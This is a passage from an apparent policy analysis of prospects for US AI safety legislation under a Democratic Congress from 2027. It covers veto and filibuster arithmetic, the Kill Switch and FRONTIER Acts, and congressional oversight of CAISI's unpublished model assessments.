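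In AI cases, judges may more often be too lenient towards developers. A judge with no technical training would have to compare a small government team's findings with evidence from the company that built the model. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, and Congress could require them to do so in these cases.

### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, counted at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Several Republicans already support AI safety bills, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought 60 votes were probably achievable.

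Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Trump has called warnings about AI taking over a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Wiblin expected that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him.

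Before then, new AI law is most likely to pass as part of a bill that Trump can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggested using such a bill to fund CAISI properly. Trump would probably object less to a shutdown power for his Homeland Security secretary than to a rule forcing his staff to publish test results. If so, Congress may strengthen the evaluator or the executive long before it insulates either from the president.

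Bills that haven't passed by early January will lapse and must be reintroduced. Lieu, a Democrat from California, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. Politico reported that Trahan may bring back a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican partner. His absence could make a veto harder to override. House Democrats haven't decided whether to create a special AI panel, because some incoming committee leaders don't want to lose control of the subject.

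House committees do not need the president's signature to subpoena CAISI's unpublished assessments or to call Cairncross to explain why the assessments stopped. The administration might resist for months, but some former CAISI officials could testify sooner.

The Senate can also demand promises from nominees. Before it confirmed Elliot Richardson as attorney general in 1973, he promised the Watergate special prosecutor wide independence. Because of that promise, he resigned rather than fire the prosecutor, Archibald Cox. The Senate could refuse to confirm the next Commerce secretary or head of NIST unless the nominee publicly commits to releasing CAISI's findings.
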